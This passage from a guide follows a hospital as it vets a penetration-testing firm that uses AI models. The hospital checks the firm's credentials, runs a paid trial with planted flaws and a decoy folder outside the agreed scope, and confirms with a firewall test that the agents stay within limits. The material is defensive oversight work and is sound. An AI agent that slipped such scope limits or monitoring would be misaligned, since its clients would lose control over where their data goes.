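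Ratings also can't cover most of what the hospital wants to know. *Supply Chain Characteristics as Predictors of Cyber Risk* (2022) describes them as an approximate signal, limited to data that anyone can observe from outside. A scan can find an outdated web server at the testing firm, but not a freelancer's personal chatbot account or an agent with too much freedom. The research company Forrester expects the scores to lose influence as clients look for information they can act on (*Cyber Risk Ratings Fade Out; Actionable Intelligence Takes The Spotlight*, 2026).

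The hospital can reasonably use a rating as a quick first check. If the firm's score is terrible, the hospital should ask why. The firm might have a good explanation, such as keeping deliberately vulnerable machines online for training. If the score is good, the hospital should still ask all its other questions. None of these studies looked at firms that test clients' systems with AI, so nobody should present their ratios as the odds for such a firm.

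### Small firms and small clients

Heavy demands favour large firms. A consultancy with thousands of employees can give a questionnaire to a dedicated department, while in a 40-person firm the best tester may have to answer it. Henry (2019) cites a RiskRecon estimate that each extra question on an assessment costs $11.62 to $34. The estimate is old and comes from a company that sells an alternative, but at that rate a 300-question form would cost about $3,500 to $10,200, which is a lot for a $40,000 test. Fourteen questions would cost about $160 to $480, though answering a request for documents probably takes longer than ticking a box.

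The hospital can make things easier for a small firm by accepting documents the firm already has, such as its application to the lab, instead of requiring a new form. The hospital should also pay for any trial, because a small firm can't give away three days of work to every possible client. But it shouldn't lower its standards on who can see its data, since a leak from a small firm does just as much harm as one from a large firm.

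Large firms should have to answer the questions too. They are more likely to have a department that writes good answers, but that department may never have met the people who will do the test. They may also pass work to subcontractors. Ponemon Sullivan Report's *State of Third-Party Risk Assessments* describes a survey in which only 42 percent of organisations assessed the risks from their suppliers' subcontractors, some of them only for critical suppliers.

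Small clients have a different problem. A dental practice that spends $3,000 on a test can't demand new contract terms from a global consultancy, and it may have nobody who can read an audit report. It still has some options that don't depend on bargaining power:

- It can look up certificates and accreditations in public registers, which takes minutes and needs no permission.
- It can ask to see the lab's approval on a shared screen. A firm that has it can show it quickly, so refusing makes little sense even for a small sale.
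- It can give the testers less. Fictional patients, a separate test server and logins that expire on Friday protect the practice whatever the contract says.
- It can buy jointly with other practices, or through an association that vets one firm for all of them.

If the consultancy still won't answer, the practice can hire a smaller firm for which a $3,000 contract matters, or buy a simpler test that doesn't use a restricted model. It gives up some capability, but it doesn't have to give system access to a firm that won't answer its questions.

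Clients of any size should also check whether their vetting works. ProcessUnity, which sells software for managing suppliers, surveyed 1,465 people who manage them, according to Corporate Compliance Insights' *ProcessUnity Research Finds Third-Party Risk Management Confidence Outpaces Breach Reality* (2026). In ProcessUnity's *The State of Third-Party Risk Assessments 2026* (2026), 53 percent of companies believed their assessments were effective, but only 49 percent measured this. A simple measure is how often an answer changed a decision. If the hospital has vetted 50 suppliers and has never rejected one, added a condition or reduced a supplier's access, it is probably collecting answers without using them.

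### The hospital checks the four claims

Suppose the hospital asks the 40-person firm the 14 questions in December 2026. The answers here are invented, but a client could get answers like them.

**"We are an AI lab's partner."** The firm appears in Anthropic's services directory at the Select level, with 12 certified employees. The claim is true, but the hospital gives it almost no weight because the level doesn't measure security testing. The firm discloses that it would earn referral credit if the hospital bought Claude, so the hospital decides to get its advice on chatbot models from someone else.

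**"We are verified for cyber work."** An employee shares their screen and opens the firm's page in Anthropic's portal. The firm has had Red Team Access since November, but it has never applied for approval to sell penetration tests to clients. The manager thought Red Team Access was enough. The claim is therefore true, but the firm is not yet allowed to use the relaxed safeguards on the portal. The manager admits the mistake and applies the same day, and the hospital counts this in the firm's favour.

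**"We hold SOC 2 and ISO certificates."** The ISO certificate covers only a service that monitors firewalls, so the hospital sets it aside. The SOC 2 report is better because it is a Type II report in the firm's own name and includes the testing team. The auditor found that one account had stayed open for nine days after a tester left, but the firm can show that nobody used it and that its staff software now closes accounts automatically. The audit ended in June, before the firm had a restricted model, so the hospital accepts the report only as evidence about how the firm protects data.

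The hospital also spot-checks one tester's laptop on a video call. It is encrypted, as the firm claimed.

**"We monitor all model use."** This claim is false. The firm logs what happens in its own workspace, but two freelancers use their own laptops, where they could open any chatbot. The head of testing also reviews all the alerts, including those about their own use. The firm may have believed the claim, since the freelancers joined after the web page was written. The hospital would have missed these problems if it had only asked the firm to confirm the claim.

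After two days of work, the hospital has found that one of the firm's claims is true but hardly matters, one is true but doesn't yet cover the job, one is partly useful and one is false. It has no sign that the firm lied, but it still doesn't know whether the firm is any good at finding flaws.

### A paid trial with planted flaws

The hospital offers the firm $5,000 for a three-day trial in February. The trial is client work, so it can't begin until Anthropic has approved the service. The firm shows the approval in January.

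The hospital's developers make a copy of the portal with fictional patients and plant ten flaws in it. Some are easy, such as a default password, and others require several steps, such as using one patient's login to reach another patient's results. The developers write the flaws themselves because the model may have seen the solutions to public training exercises. They also add two harmless features that look like flaws and place a decoy folder on a server outside the authorised scope. The firm knows this is a trial but not the number or kind of flaws.

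The testers who do the trial should be the same ones who will do the real job. Otherwise the firm could use its best people for the trial and send others to do the job.

The firm reports 11 findings. Eight are planted flaws, one is a flaw the developers introduced by accident, and two are false alarms. One false alarm is a harmless feature that the firm rated "critical". When the hospital asks why, the firm finds that a senior tester had approved the model's explanation without trying the attack.

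Eight out of ten is a good score, but ten flaws are too few for a precise grade. If a firm normally found only 30 percent of such flaws, and each result was independent, it would find eight or more in about one test in 600. So the hospital can be fairly sure that this firm is better than that. But a firm that normally found 70 percent would do as well 38 percent of the time, so the hospital shouldn't prefer this firm to a rival that found seven. The two flaws the firm missed are probably more useful than the score. If both took several steps to exploit, the hospital can ask for more time on such attacks in the real test.

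The hospital then checks the log against five connections from its own network records. Four match, but the fifth does not. It came from a coding assistant that a tester had used to write and run a script. The assistant runs on another company's model, which the firm had left off its list. The trial exposed this omission when only fictional data had reached that company.

Nobody opened the decoy folder. This could just mean that no agent came across it, so the hospital also asks the firm to point an agent at the decoy's address. The firewall blocks the connection. Ward and Smith similarly advises clients to test whether the limits on what an AI model can do actually work, rather than assume they do.

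### The decision

The hospital hires the firm to test the portal in April, on six conditions:

1. The firm shows Anthropic's approval for the service again on the first morning. If the approval has gone, the testers work by hand on the parts of the portal that the hospital has listed, for a lower fee.
2. The two freelancers use the firm's laptops, which block other AI services, or they stay off the job.
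3. Somebody other than the head of testing reads the alerts.
4. The testers don't use the coding assistant on the hospital's data.
5. A person reproduces every critical finding before it goes into the report, since a tester skipped this step in the trial.
6. Agents work only on the test server, with a tester present. The firm hasn't shown that it can run them safely on live systems, and the hospital doesn't need it to.

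All six go into the contract, and the hospital holds back half the fee until the firm has finished its follow-up work.

The firm might refuse some of these conditions. The hospital could compromise on the coding assistant if the firm showed that the other company deletes prompts quickly, which would address the same risk. It shouldn't compromise on the freelancers' laptops, because it then couldn't know where information about its security flaws had gone. If the approval the firm showed in January had turned out to be altered, the hospital should have rejected the firm, however well the testers had done in the trial.

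Neither the trial nor the firm's credentials show that the firm can attack an AI system, so the hospital doesn't hire it to test the appointment chatbot. If the hospital wants the firm to test the chatbot too, it can run another small trial on a copy with a few planted weaknesses.
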